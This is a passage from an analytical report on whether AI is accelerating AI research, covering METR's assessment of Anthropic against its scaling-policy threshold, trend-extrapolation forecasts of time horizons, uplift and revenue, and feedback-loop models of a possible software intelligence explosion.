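| November 9 | System card for Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met the threshold, but the assessment is uncertain |
| November 10 | Amended prospectus | The company has met the threshold, based on expected future models |

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the last two statements, which can both be true because the system card assesses a single model, whereas the prospectus describes where Anthropic expects its research to go. Anthropic said in the prospectus that it had relied on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The policy allows this because it covers expected as well as observed progress.

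The public and private versions of the August report are harder to reconcile. In the public version, Anthropic ruled out a factor of 2 for now. In the private version, it thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that it "seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97x, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two."

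METR's criticism is reasonable. The difference between 1.97x and 2x is tiny compared with the uncertainty in any of these estimates, so a reader who learned only that the figure was below 2 would be misled. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its models posed a low catastrophic risk as of July 15. But METR thought the company had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold by then, almost four months before Anthropic announced it.

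### Has Anthropic crossed it?

Cotra concluded on November 6, from METR's report and the wording of the policy, that the threshold had apparently already been crossed. Four days later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. This supports her conclusion only in part, because Anthropic based its decision partly on models that did not exist yet, while Cotra was describing what had already happened.

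The answer for October 2026 depends partly on what has to double. METR's central estimates meet the test if the overall pace must be twice the old one and AI must be a plausible cause. They fall short if AI alone must double the pace, because when AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, the company is only 1.67 times as fast as it would be without AI. Cotra's summary of the policy supports the first, easier test, but in the August report Anthropic discussed whether AI was speeding up its research by a factor of 2, which is closer to the second.

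METR's baseline also differs slightly from the policy's. METR compared the past year with the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025, but the policy refers to the *fastest* sustained pace before AI contributed much. If Anthropic's fastest sustained pace was 1.2 times METR's baseline, the measured 1.9x would become about 1.6x. But AI was already contributing something by 2025, so METR's baseline may include a little of the effect it was meant to exclude, which would make the true acceleration larger than measured.

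Read strictly, the numbers therefore leave the question open, but an early warning threshold does not require certainty. The company's estimates had been near 2x since August and did not fall with more recent models.

### Replies to the assessment

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to know exactly by how much. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other labs how to speed up.

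Brinsa is less satisfied with this arrangement. If each model helps build the next, a delay in disclosing the company's internal progress uses up time in which outsiders could still respond. By the time the public learns about one generation, staff may be using its successor. Readers of the August report, for example, didn't learn until November that Anthropic's private estimate had been so close to 2x.

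Mowshowitz was not surprised by the result and thought it matched what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months. He suggested that Congress subpoena the full report. That would let someone other than METR check the evidence without giving it to competitors, provided the material stayed confidential.

METR's report covers only one company. It is unclear whether other developers have sped up by a similar amount, and the 1.4x estimate, which includes all developers, does not measure any one of them individually. The 1.9x calculation could be repeated for other developers with scores for their unreleased models and the dates staff began using them. Separating AI's share of the speedup from the effects of hiring, new methods and extra chips would require much deeper access, and even with that access, METR's estimate of AI's share was a guess.

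## Forecasts made by extending trends

METR's assessment covers one company in one month. To estimate when AI might do most AI research by itself, forecasters usually extend the trend of a quantity that has grown steadily and choose the value at which they think AI will have reached that milestone. They have data on the trend but very little evidence about which value to choose.

### Extending time horizons

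The best-known curve of this kind is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. If the horizon is now $H_0$ and doubles every $d$ months, the number of months until it reaches some target $H^*$ is

$$t = d \cdot \log_2 \frac{H^*}{H_0}$$

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives METR's latest figures. In March 2025, the time horizon on METR's tasks, mostly software, was about an hour. In November 2026, public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

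METR's original estimate was 7 months. According to the early-2026 post *METR Time Horizons*, METR had noted from the start that progress might have sped up in 2024, but it had only six data points for that period. When METR added longer tasks and newer models, the faster trend held up. The choice between the two rates makes a large difference to the forecast:

| Target horizon | Hours of human work | Months from November 2026, doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
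|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | 167 | 9 | 18 |
| One working year | 2,000 | 22 | 43 |
| Three working years | 6,000 | 28 | 55 |

Lifland and colleagues say this method has "huge weaknesses" and name two. Nobody knows which horizon would let a company do without its human programmers, and it isn't clear that any finite horizon would. People also disagree strongly about how far the curve will bend upward.

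Forecasters have had to guess the required horizon, and their guesses change a lot. In April 2026, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon an Automated Coder would need, measured at an 80% success rate, from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). A threefold cut removes 1.6 doublings, which at his assumed four months per doubling brings the milestone forward by about six months, even if the trend itself doesn't change.

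*METR Time Horizons* contains a similar guess, that horizons of around six months would probably be enough for AI companies to speed up their research by about 2x. METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had already doubled by October 2026, when the public models' horizon was about 27 hours. Six months of work is about 1,000 hours, or 37 times as long. Anthropic's internal models were presumably ahead of the public ones, but a 37-fold gap is more than five doublings, or about a year and a half of progress at the current rate.

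The second weakness is that the curve may not keep its shape. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) notes that it could bend down if growth in chips, staff and investment slows. It also gives two reasons the curve could bend up. AI may speed up its own development, and if AI eventually beats people at tasks of every length, its horizon has to become infinite at some point, which steady doubling never achieves.

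Suppose each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The first three doublings take 9.8 months instead of 10.8, a difference that would be hard to notice in noisy data. But the horizon reaches a working year after 17 months instead of 22, and becomes infinite after 36. If each doubling takes 20% less time, the horizon becomes infinite after 18 months.

### Benchmark tasks and real tasks

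METR's tasks are easier to grade than much of what researchers do. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tests from the November update that required more judgment. In one, METR had models design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

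Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR's trend with OpenAI's and Google's published results for agents on the companies' internal work. At an 80% success rate, METR's trend implied horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the trend implied.

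If the ratio stayed at 33, real work would follow the same curve about 18 months later, which is five doublings at METR's rate. The delay would lengthen if the ratio kept growing, as Naam says it has. Some of the gap may arise because Naam inferred the METR horizons from models' ECI scores, and because researchers choose which tasks to give their agents, while METR gives every model the same set. Still, OpenAI's agents completed only 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks unaided in October, which is hard to reconcile with a 27-hour horizon on ordinary research work.

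### Extending uplift

In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues switched to coding uplift as their preferred quantity. They thought they could guess the uplift at the Automated Coder milestone more reliably than the time horizon. Their simple version assumes that uplift minus 1, the gain from AI, doubles at a fixed interval. If uplift is now $U_0$, the target is $U^*$ and the gain doubles every $d$ months, the wait is

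$$t = d \cdot \log_2 \frac{U^* - 1}{U_0 - 1}$$

Kokotajlo's median guesses were a present uplift of 2x, a doubling time of 5 months and a target of 20x. The gain, which is the uplift minus 1, then has to grow from 1 to 19. This takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

The table repeats the calculation with other inputs. The 4x comes from the Anthropic staff survey published in April, and the 3.6-month doubling time is Lifland and colleagues' figure for the surveys before Kokotajlo's adjustment. The 1.2x and 1.04x are close to the two results of METR's late-2025 trial, and Kokotajlo treats 1.04x as roughly a lower bound.

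| Uplift in August 2026 | Months per doubling | Target | Doublings needed | Months | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4x | 3.6 | 20x | 2.7 | 10 | June 2027 |
| 2x | 5 | 20x | 4.2 | 21 | May 2028 |
| 2x | 5 | 32x | 5.0 | 25 | September 2028 |
| 1.2x | 5 | 20x | 6.6 | 33 | May 2029 |
| 1.04x | 5 | 20x | 8.9 | 44 | Spring 2030 |

Raising the target from 20x to 32x, the median in the group's full model, delays the milestone by less than four months. Using the trial's figures instead of the staff's estimates delays it by almost two years. The forecast therefore depends much more on the disputed measurement of how much AI helps today than on the target.

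The calculation is especially sensitive when uplift is small. Going from 1.04x to 1.2x brings the date forward by nearly a year, while going from 2x to 2.16x brings it forward by a month. At exactly 1x there is no gain to double, so the formula gives no date at all, and both of METR's late-2025 confidence intervals included 1x. (The last two rows are also probably too late, because they assume that nothing improved between the trial and August.)

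Kokotajlo used a doubling time of 5 months, longer than the surveys implied, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt's subjective sense that uplift was growing more slowly.

The full model adds expected changes in computing power and staff, and it lets the doubling time shrink as AI takes over more coding tasks. The three forecasters start from the same model and evidence, then adjust the results using their own judgment. In August their median dates for the Automated Coder were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. Lifland's 80% range ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

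### Extending revenue

The group's third method fits a curve that relates a model's ECI score to the annualized revenue of the leading AI developer, which has grown about tenfold for every 15 ECI points. The forecasters extend the curve and guess how much a company would be earning when it first had an Automated Coder.

Revenue is easier to observe than uplift, but it also depends on how much computing power a company reserves for customers and how much it charges them. The growth rate is uncertain too. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, but the group expected growth to slow and used five- to sevenfold a year as its median.

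The time-horizon, uplift and revenue methods gave similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues called "a somewhat encouraging sign" that the forecast was robust. The agreement would be stronger evidence if different people had chosen the inputs for each method. Kokotajlo guessed the target for all three, and someone who already expects the Automated Coder in 2028 may choose a horizon, an uplift and a revenue that fit that date. The group acknowledges this risk and says the forecasters tried not to look at results while choosing inputs, except that Lifland saw the simple uplift model's output before setting his.

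### A year of revisions

The AI Futures Project became widely known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the single most likely year for this, though their median dates were somewhat later.

In December 2025 the group replaced the model behind the scenario and moved its forecast for full automation of coding about three to five years later. The medians were in 2027 and 2028 under the old model and in 2032 under the new one. The shift came more from a change in how the group modeled automation than from new evidence. The group now expected AI to speed up research less before coding was fully automated.

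The forecasts then moved the other way:

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | Automated Coder |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Automated Coder |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | Automated Coder |
| November 2026 | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 | Superhuman AI Researcher |

The April change came mainly from new models that stayed on the fast time-horizon trend and from a shorter assumed doubling time, which fell from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. The change in the November row is larger than it looks because that row refers to a harder milestone. A *Superhuman AI Researcher* is an AI so good that a company would rather fire all its human researchers than have a team of the world's best without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given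 a 50% chance of reaching that milestone before 2029.

### The November surprise

The largest single reason for the November change was METR's report on Anthropic, from which Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. That is about what follows if the pace has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, as METR guessed. Applying the same 80% guess to the 1.9x growth in AECI scores gives 1.72 (1 plus 80% of 0.9).

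Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive set of inputs had given under a 4% chance that progress would be sped up by at least 1.7x in November 2026.

A result this unlikely can be evidence against the model, the measurement or both. Suppose someone accepted the 4% and thought METR's report was five times as likely to appear if AI's true effect was at least 1.7x than if it was smaller. The report would raise their 4% to about 17%. To reach even odds, they would have to think the report was 24 times as likely. Lifland and colleagues changed their estimate by more than that because they concluded that the model had been wrong.

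They looked for the mistake in the model's inputs and structure, but called the analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusions. One of their new forecasts implies that each extra ECI point has recently added more research uplift than earlier points did, which would partly explain the mistake. Davidson (2026), who also builds models of this kind, agrees in *Updates from METR report*. He had underestimated how much research labor a moderate rise in capability would supply. He adds that some of the recent speedup came from AI progress becoming easier, as it did with reinforcement learning, rather than from more research effort.

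If either explanation is right, the December revision was partly a mistake. The group had lengthened its forecasts largely because it expected less help from AI before full automation, but METR's report suggests that AI was already helping a great deal. In December, Lifland had also added time to the model's forecast to allow for unknown errors, but the error that appeared in 2026 was in the other direction.

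### The new extrapolations

Lifland and colleagues then made several new forecasts, some of which use *research taste*, meaning skill at choosing research directions and experiments and at learning from the results.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's self-reported uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |
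| Extend the share of Anthropic's work at each automation level | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in uplift per ECI point, if staff's reports are accurate | December 2027 |
| The same, if AI automated almost nothing a year ago | July 2027 |
| A simple model by Davidson | Sometime in 2027 |
| The August model, keeping only runs with a 1.7x speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |

Most of these dates fall within about a year of one another, but the methods share much of their evidence. Two rows use staff's reports of their own uplift, and the last one uses METR's 1.7x directly. Davidson's model also assumes that AI research can keep accelerating without more computing power. The dates would probably all move later if METR had overestimated the acceleration at Anthropic or staff had exaggerated how much AI helps them.

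The February date is also weak because of how the group produced it, which was to run its August model many times with different inputs and keep only the runs that matched METR's finding. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, fewer than 4 runs in 100 would reach 1.7x by November, and in those runs everything goes unusually fast. Filtering corrects the inputs, but if the model's structure caused the error, the remaining runs have the same flaw. The date also depends on how much history the runs must match. When the group also required a speedup of 1.2x in May, it got later dates, because runs chosen only for reaching 1.7x in November typically had AI improving faster than a rise from 1.2x to 1.7x over those months.

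The group gives a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that METR studied only the automation of AI research. People who expect broader abilities to take longer often argue that AI will lack data from other fields, and METR's report doesn't address that argument. Tadepalli largely endorsed the report's findings when it came out but became less comfortable with them over the following weeks, partly because of the possible role of experiment compute.

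Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. He agrees with the direction in which people's views have shifted but worries that some now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the default. He also thinks they should have changed their minds months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast they were moving.

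### What other forecasters expected

Before most of this evidence existed, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot study of forecasts about AI research. The forecasts, which METR published in August 2025, came from 8 people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting and 10 *superforecasters*, who have unusually good records of predicting world events.

The main question was how likely progress was to triple in speed, meaning that in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by as large a factor as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. The median answer was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters. Both groups thought that improvements made after pretraining were the part of progress most likely to accelerate, and that a large acceleration in physical computing power was unlikely.

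METR then asked how the forecasts would change if AI beat human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' changed only slightly, to 20.5%, so this result would remove most of the disagreement. AI beating people at day-long research tasks would change the forecasts little, because many participants already expected that by 2027. The expert group thought a tripling would be more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters remained much more skeptical.

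METR calls the results only suggestive because there were 18 participants, some of whom disagreed by several orders of magnitude. Events haven't settled the question either, since the last two-year period that could count runs from the start of 2027 to the end of 2028. If 2027 averaged twice the old pace, 2028 would have to average four times the old pace. METR's estimate for Anthropic is about 2x, but it covers only one company's test scores and uses a later, probably faster baseline.

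Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts whose target dates had passed. Over the 18 months to October 2026, superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Only AI company leaders were mostly too optimistic, and not by much. Todd suggests that you would have done pretty well by taking what these leaders predicted for six months ahead and expecting it in six to 18 months.

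Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, they reached $100 billion in July. Todd's own forecasts were also too low. In March 2025, he extended the trend to the end of 2026 and projected, among other things, a score of 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics. Models reached 94% by September.

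This record favors bold forecasts, but the questions all covered the same industry over the same 18 months, so they were far from independent. Because AI progress was fast, nearly everyone who forecast high numbers did well on nearly every question, including people whose reasons were poor. If progress had been slow, the ranking would have been reversed.

### Simple lines and detailed stories

The AI Futures Project's best guess is that extending quantitative trends has a better record than intuition alone. One of its examples is predicting that human-level AI will arrive when computing power matches estimates of the human brain's. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used this method to predict the late 2020s. A 2023 survey of AI academics gave a median of 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition. It is too early to know which forecasts are right, but as of late 2026, Kurzweil's and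 Legg's look much closer. The method can still give a wrong date. In 1988 Hans Moravec used it to predict 2010, which he later changed to 2040.

Time horizons allow a rough test of trend extrapolation over a shorter period. If the time horizon started at one hour in March 2025 and doubled every 7 months, as in METR's longer-term trend, it would reach about 7 hours by November 2026. Doubling every 3 to 5 months, as METR had tentatively suggested for recent models, would give 16 to 100 hours. METR's latest figure of up to 27 hours falls inside that range, although METR measured it on different tasks. Extending the trend worked well only when it was fitted to the most recent data.

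Extending the trend also did better than a careful argument for a slowdown. *METR Time Horizons* reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.5 months in early 2026, but predicted a return to the 7-month trend during 2026 or 2027, because companies could not keep expanding reinforcement learning so quickly once it used a large share of their computing power. This reasoning was plausible, and the slowdown still has a year to appear, but in November 2026 the doubling time was 3.6 months.

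*AI 2027* was a much more detailed scenario, and events have moved more slowly than it predicted. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared its numbers with what had happened and estimated that, by February 2026, the measures they tracked were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised that estimate to about 75% in July. At 65%, the takeover of AI research that the scenario places in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Most of the qualitative predictions for 2025 were on schedule, but those for mid-2026 did worse. For instance, the scenario predicted that the Chinese government would merge the country's leading AI projects, and by August the group saw no sign of it.

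The average pace combines measures that differ widely. In the February grading, the group thought AI's research uplift was 17% of what the scenario had predicted for that date, the weakest result of any measure. Nine months later, it calculated from METR's report that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario.

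## Why past trends say little about a feedback loop

A forecaster who extends a trend assumes its causes will stay the same. A feedback loop, in which AI improves AI research and the research then produces better AI, would change those causes. Even an accurate record of the past decade could then be consistent with several very different futures.

### What changes when AI does the research

Until recently, AI progress came from people and chips, and companies added both at fairly steady rates. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites estimates that staff at frontier companies grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, and that the supply of chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. Ideas got harder to find, but research effort grew fast enough to make up for it, so progress followed a roughly straight line on a logarithmic scale.

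AI that does research adds a second source of research effort, which depends on how good the AI already is. As soon as a new model is ready, a company can put it to work on the next one. If AI did all the research, even today's pace of efficiency improvements would expand the AI workforce a hundredfold within months or years, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

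The growth equation from earlier, $\dot{A}/A = \theta A^{\phi-1}F^{\lambda}$, shows what the old data leave out. Suppose research effort $F$ rises in proportion to $A^c$, where $A$ is the level of software and $c$ measures how much extra effort better AI supplies. Substituting this gives

$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = g A^{k}, \qquad k = c\lambda - (1-\phi)$$

If $k$ is positive, the labor that AI adds more than offsets the rising difficulty of finding new ideas, and progress speeds up by itself. If $k$ is negative, the added labor is too small to offset that difficulty.

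We can learn about $\lambda$ and $\phi$ from data on the years when people did all the research, provided we know how fast effort grew, but not about $c$, because the quality of AI had almost no effect on how much research got done in those years. For a company where $\lambda$ is 1 and $1-\phi$ is two thirds, $r$, the returns to research effort, is 1.5. Its $k$ is 0.3 if $c$ is 0.97 and −0.3 if $c$ is 0.37. The company's history up to the arrival of useful AI would be the same either way.

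We can estimate how quickly ideas run out from the older data. Estimating the rest of the feedback loop requires data from the short period in which AI has contributed noticeably to AI research.

### The simplest model

Set $A$ to 1 today. Solving the equation gives

$$\ln A = -\frac{1}{k}\ln(1 - kgt)$$

or simply $gt$ when $k$ is zero. A value of 1 a year for $g$ is realistic. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* puts the fall in the compute needed to match GPT-2's training performance at 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, which averages about 0.94 a year on this scale. The table shows $\ln A$ for three values of $k$:

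| Time from now | k = 0.3 | k = 0 | k = −0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| 1 year | 1.19 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| 2 years | 3.1 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 3 years | 7.7 | 3.0 | 2.1 |

After six months, the three cases are nearly impossible to tell apart. If each unit of $\ln A$ is worth 8 points on a capability index, the first and third columns differ by 0.6 points, far less than the uncertainty in a single model's score. After three years, software is about 2,150 times as efficient in the first column, 20 times in the second and 8.5 times in the third.

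The first column, with $k$ at 0.3, stops being credible after about two years and two months, when software would be doubling in under three months. Frontier training runs now take about that long, so a company would have a new algorithm before it had finished training a model with the last one. After three years and four months, the formula reaches infinity, which cannot happen.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, add that equations of this kind put no limit on how much research can happen at once, so with enough researchers they allow unlimited progress in five minutes.

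The model also understates progress in the last column because it leaves out further growth in chips and staff. A company with a negative $k$ that kept adding chips and staff at the old rate would still make steady progress, and AI would raise that steady rate. For the company above with $k$ at −0.3, progress would eventually settle at 2.2 times the old pace.

METR found that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled. A self-sustaining loop would produce a doubling as it accelerated, but a loop too weak to sustain itself could produce the same doubling and then level off. We can't tell from the doubling alone whether the acceleration will compound. Cotra says that if it does, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

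### Counting AI's help twice

A recent trend in AI progress already reflects some of AI's help with research. If a forecaster extends that trend and adds a speedup for AI to account for a feedback loop, the forecast counts part of that help twice.

METR's time horizons double about every 3.6 months, and AI was already speeding up research while they grew. At that rate, getting from 27 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours would take 22 months. If AI sped up progress by an average of 1.3x over the period behind the trend and speeds it up by 1.7x now, progress is faster than the trend by a factor of 1.7/1.3, or about 1.3, and it would take 17 months. A forecaster who applied the full 1.7x would shorten the doubling time to 2.1 months and get 13 months, which counts AI's earlier help twice.

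The AI Futures Project found a subtler version of this mistake in its own model in August 2026. The model converts growth in effective compute into growth in time horizons, using an estimate of how much effective compute each doubling of the horizon takes. For simplicity, the group had assumed that effective compute was growing only as fast as it would with human researchers alone.

Suppose horizons double three times a year. Effective compute would also double three times a year without AI, but it doubles four times with AI's help. The old method leaves AI's help out of past compute growth, so it would equate one doubling of compute with one doubling of the horizon. Its forecast includes AI's help, so four doublings of compute a year would lead to a prediction of four doublings of the horizon, when the observed number is three. A milestone six doublings away would seem to be 18 months off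 instead of two years. The group dropped the assumption that AI had not contributed to past growth because its contribution had become too large to ignore.

An earlier error in the group's work had a similar effect. The model behind *AI 2027* treated a constant uplift as a permanent increase in the growth rate, so doubling the speed of software research once would double the rate of software progress forever. The AI Futures Project corrected this in December 2025. When ideas get harder to find, a one-time doubling of research effort speeds up progress for a while, and then the old rate returns. With $r$ at 1.5 and software efficiency normally tripling each year, the company gets about 11 months ahead of where it would have been and stays that far ahead.

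A forecast may still add whatever AI will contribute beyond its present share. Lifland and colleagues give two reasons why their feedback model, when restricted to match METR's report, gave an earlier date for a Superhuman AI Researcher than a straight line through recent gains in research taste. The model includes this added contribution, and the restricted runs start with AI that already has better research taste.

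### Davidson's model

The best-known attempt to build the loop into a forecast is a model that Tom Davidson published in 2023. He starts with a guess, based on estimates of the human brain's computing power, at how much effective compute it would take to train AI that can do all of AI research. He then splits software and hardware research into many tasks and assumes a gap between the effective compute needed for AI to do 20% of them and the amount needed for it to do them all.

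From there the calculation is a loop. The amount of research depends on the share of tasks AI can do and on the compute available for experiments and for running AI workers. A formula with diminishing returns converts that research into better software. Better software multiplied by training compute gives more effective compute, which lets AI take over more tasks.

With Davidson's original settings, the model predicted human-level AI in 2040. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than he had assumed, and the AI Futures Project says that updating those inputs moves the date to the late 2020s or early 2030s. The model also suggests that AI may go from helping human researchers a little to being able to replace them in only a few years, because partial automation already speeds up further progress.

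In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) credit the model with making its assumptions explicit. They also point out that its results depend mostly on how fast AI takes over research tasks and how far it can go, both of which are very uncertain. They add that nobody has systematically replicated or stress-tested the model. New data led to corrections in its figures for compute and algorithms, which belong to the old trend, but the size of the gap between 20% and 100% remained a guess.

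Davidson's newer, simpler model, one of those behind the November forecasts, predicts superintelligence in around a year if software progress can sustain itself. Because the prediction assumes that software progress can sustain itself, it isn't evidence that software progress will do so.

### Can software progress sustain itself?

Most published estimates try to measure $r$. If AI does all the research, and research effort grows in proportion to the level of software, progress accelerates when $r$ is above 1 and slows when it is below 1.

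Ho and Whitfill derived the central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 cited earlier by comparing software progress in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models with the number of papers published in each field. Chan and colleagues calculate that if $r$ stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, its pace would rise tenfold within about a year and a half.

The uncertainty range includes values below 1, and the data are poor. A count of language-model papers misses ideas borrowed from other fields, such as residual connections, which came largely from computer vision. Ho and Whitfill had only an average growth rate for software progress, so they had to assume that the rate had been constant.

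They also tried a method that doesn't use papers. On a steady path, $r$ equals the growth of software divided by the growth of research effort. For OpenAI from 2022 to 2025, they put yearly growth in natural logarithms at about 1.3 for compute and 0.85 for staff, and gave compute a weight of about two thirds because it took about two thirds of the money. With software growing at 1.1, this works out as

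$$r = \frac{1.1}{0.67 \times 1.3 + 0.33 \times 0.85} \approx 0.96$$

This is just below the threshold, and the effective value of $r$ could be even lower, because AI can multiply research labor without multiplying the chips for experiments. If labor has a weight of only a third, the effective value falls by two thirds, which puts all of Ho and Whitfill's estimates below 1, including those from papers.

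The result also depends on how fast software has been improving, on which estimates differ widely. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists several, and the table applies the formula above to four of them:

| Yearly gain in software efficiency | r | r with experiment compute fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5x (pretraining only, at frontier scale) | 0.80 | 0.26 |
| 3x (pretraining only) | 0.95 | 0.31 |
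| 3.5x (all of training) | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| 10x (all of training) | 2.00 | 0.66 |

With Greenblatt's weight of 0.55 on labor, the value in the last row would be 1.2 with experiment compute fixed, which is above the threshold. So people who agree about how the loop works can still disagree about whether it sustains itself, because they disagree about what has already happened.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* more directly estimates how much more productive research becomes each time models gain a point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. It finds that acceleration sustains itself if each point adds at least 15% to research productivity. The uplift that engineers report suggests each point has added about 9% since coding agents arrived, though the figure has been rising.

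Both percentages are uncertain. The 9% comes partly from self-reports, which are probably too high. The 15% depends on $r$. If a company gains 8 points each time its software efficiency triples, each point has to add just under 15% when $r$ is 1, but only a little under 10% when $r$ is 1.5, which is close to the present 9%.

The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model is based on research taste instead. With median settings, and without extra compute or better coding, each doubling of AI's research uplift would take 20% longer than the one before, so the loop would die out. But in 38% of the model's simulations, the doublings got faster. None of these methods supports a confident answer, and each depends on at least one quantity that nobody had measured well before AI began doing research.

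### The case that trends will persist

Sarma and colleagues note that extrapolation has worked reasonably well in neighboring fields, most famously with Moore's law, the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip. AI's own trends have also continued even as researchers replaced architectures, training data and training methods several times, so extending the trend line would often have given good forecasts. Perhaps using AI systems to do research is just another such change, and the trends will continue through it too.

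Moore's law is an especially good example because it already involved a feedback loop. Engineers design chips with software that runs on chips, so better chips helped them design better ones, yet growth stayed close to exponential. Chan and colleagues reply that AI can take over more of the work. Chip-design software never came close to replacing the engineers, whereas Claude already leads about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development work. The AI trend has also changed pace before, since time horizons began doubling faster around the time reasoning models arrived.

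The AI Futures Project's rule of thumb is that a trend will probably continue for about as long as it has already lasted. By that rule, the growth in time horizons since 2019 should continue for several more years, but Anthropic's faster pace, which began only in October 2025, should continue for about one more year.

Companies may also need more and more automation just to keep progress on its past trend. By Ho and Whitfill's figures, research effort at OpenAI grew about 3.2-fold a year. If shortages of chips, power or money halved that growth on a logarithmic scale, effort would grow only 1.8-fold a year, and AI would have to supply another 1.8-fold increase every year to make up the difference. After three years, AI would be multiplying research effort by 5.6, and the chart would show the same straight line as before.

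This is a good reason to doubt that automation must produce visible acceleration, but a weaker reason to expect the trend to continue, because that would require AI's help to grow at just the right speed to offset the slowdown. AI could also speed up growth in the number of chips, since better models earn more revenue, which pays for more chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* points out that this loop is already operating, though more slowly than a loop through software alone would.

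AI's early contributions may also be the easy ones. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent that helps optimize an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples, and cite several researchers who think AI has so far picked only the low-hanging fruit. If those researchers are right, progress could jump when agents are first introduced and slow down once they have made the easy improvements.

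*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls such episodes "growth spurts" and considers them very likely. A kernel that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed, no matter how good the AI working on it is. And if AI improves only one of two procedures that a training run needs, the other soon accounts for nearly all the cost. A spurt would end unless the next generation of AI could also improve what was left. The apple-picking comparison dates from April 2026, and AI can lead more kinds of work now than it could then, so the range of improvements within its reach is not fixed.

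Data might also run short. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that the loop doesn't need an ever larger supply, because software progress means getting the same capability from less data as well as less compute. The data does have to get better, and once AI surpasses human experts, there are no better human examples to learn from. Forethought expects this to slow the loop but not stop it, because reinforcement learning can already produce data of superhuman quality.

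Saturated benchmarks could also make progress look steady when it is accelerating. According to Sarma and colleagues, leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years of release. A forecaster who extends a curve of these scores may predict later scores correctly but misjudge the abilities they are meant to measure.

### Retraining as a brake

A better algorithm doesn't improve the AI systems doing the research until someone trains a model with it. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) is a rough research note on how much retraining slows a feedback loop that would otherwise accelerate.

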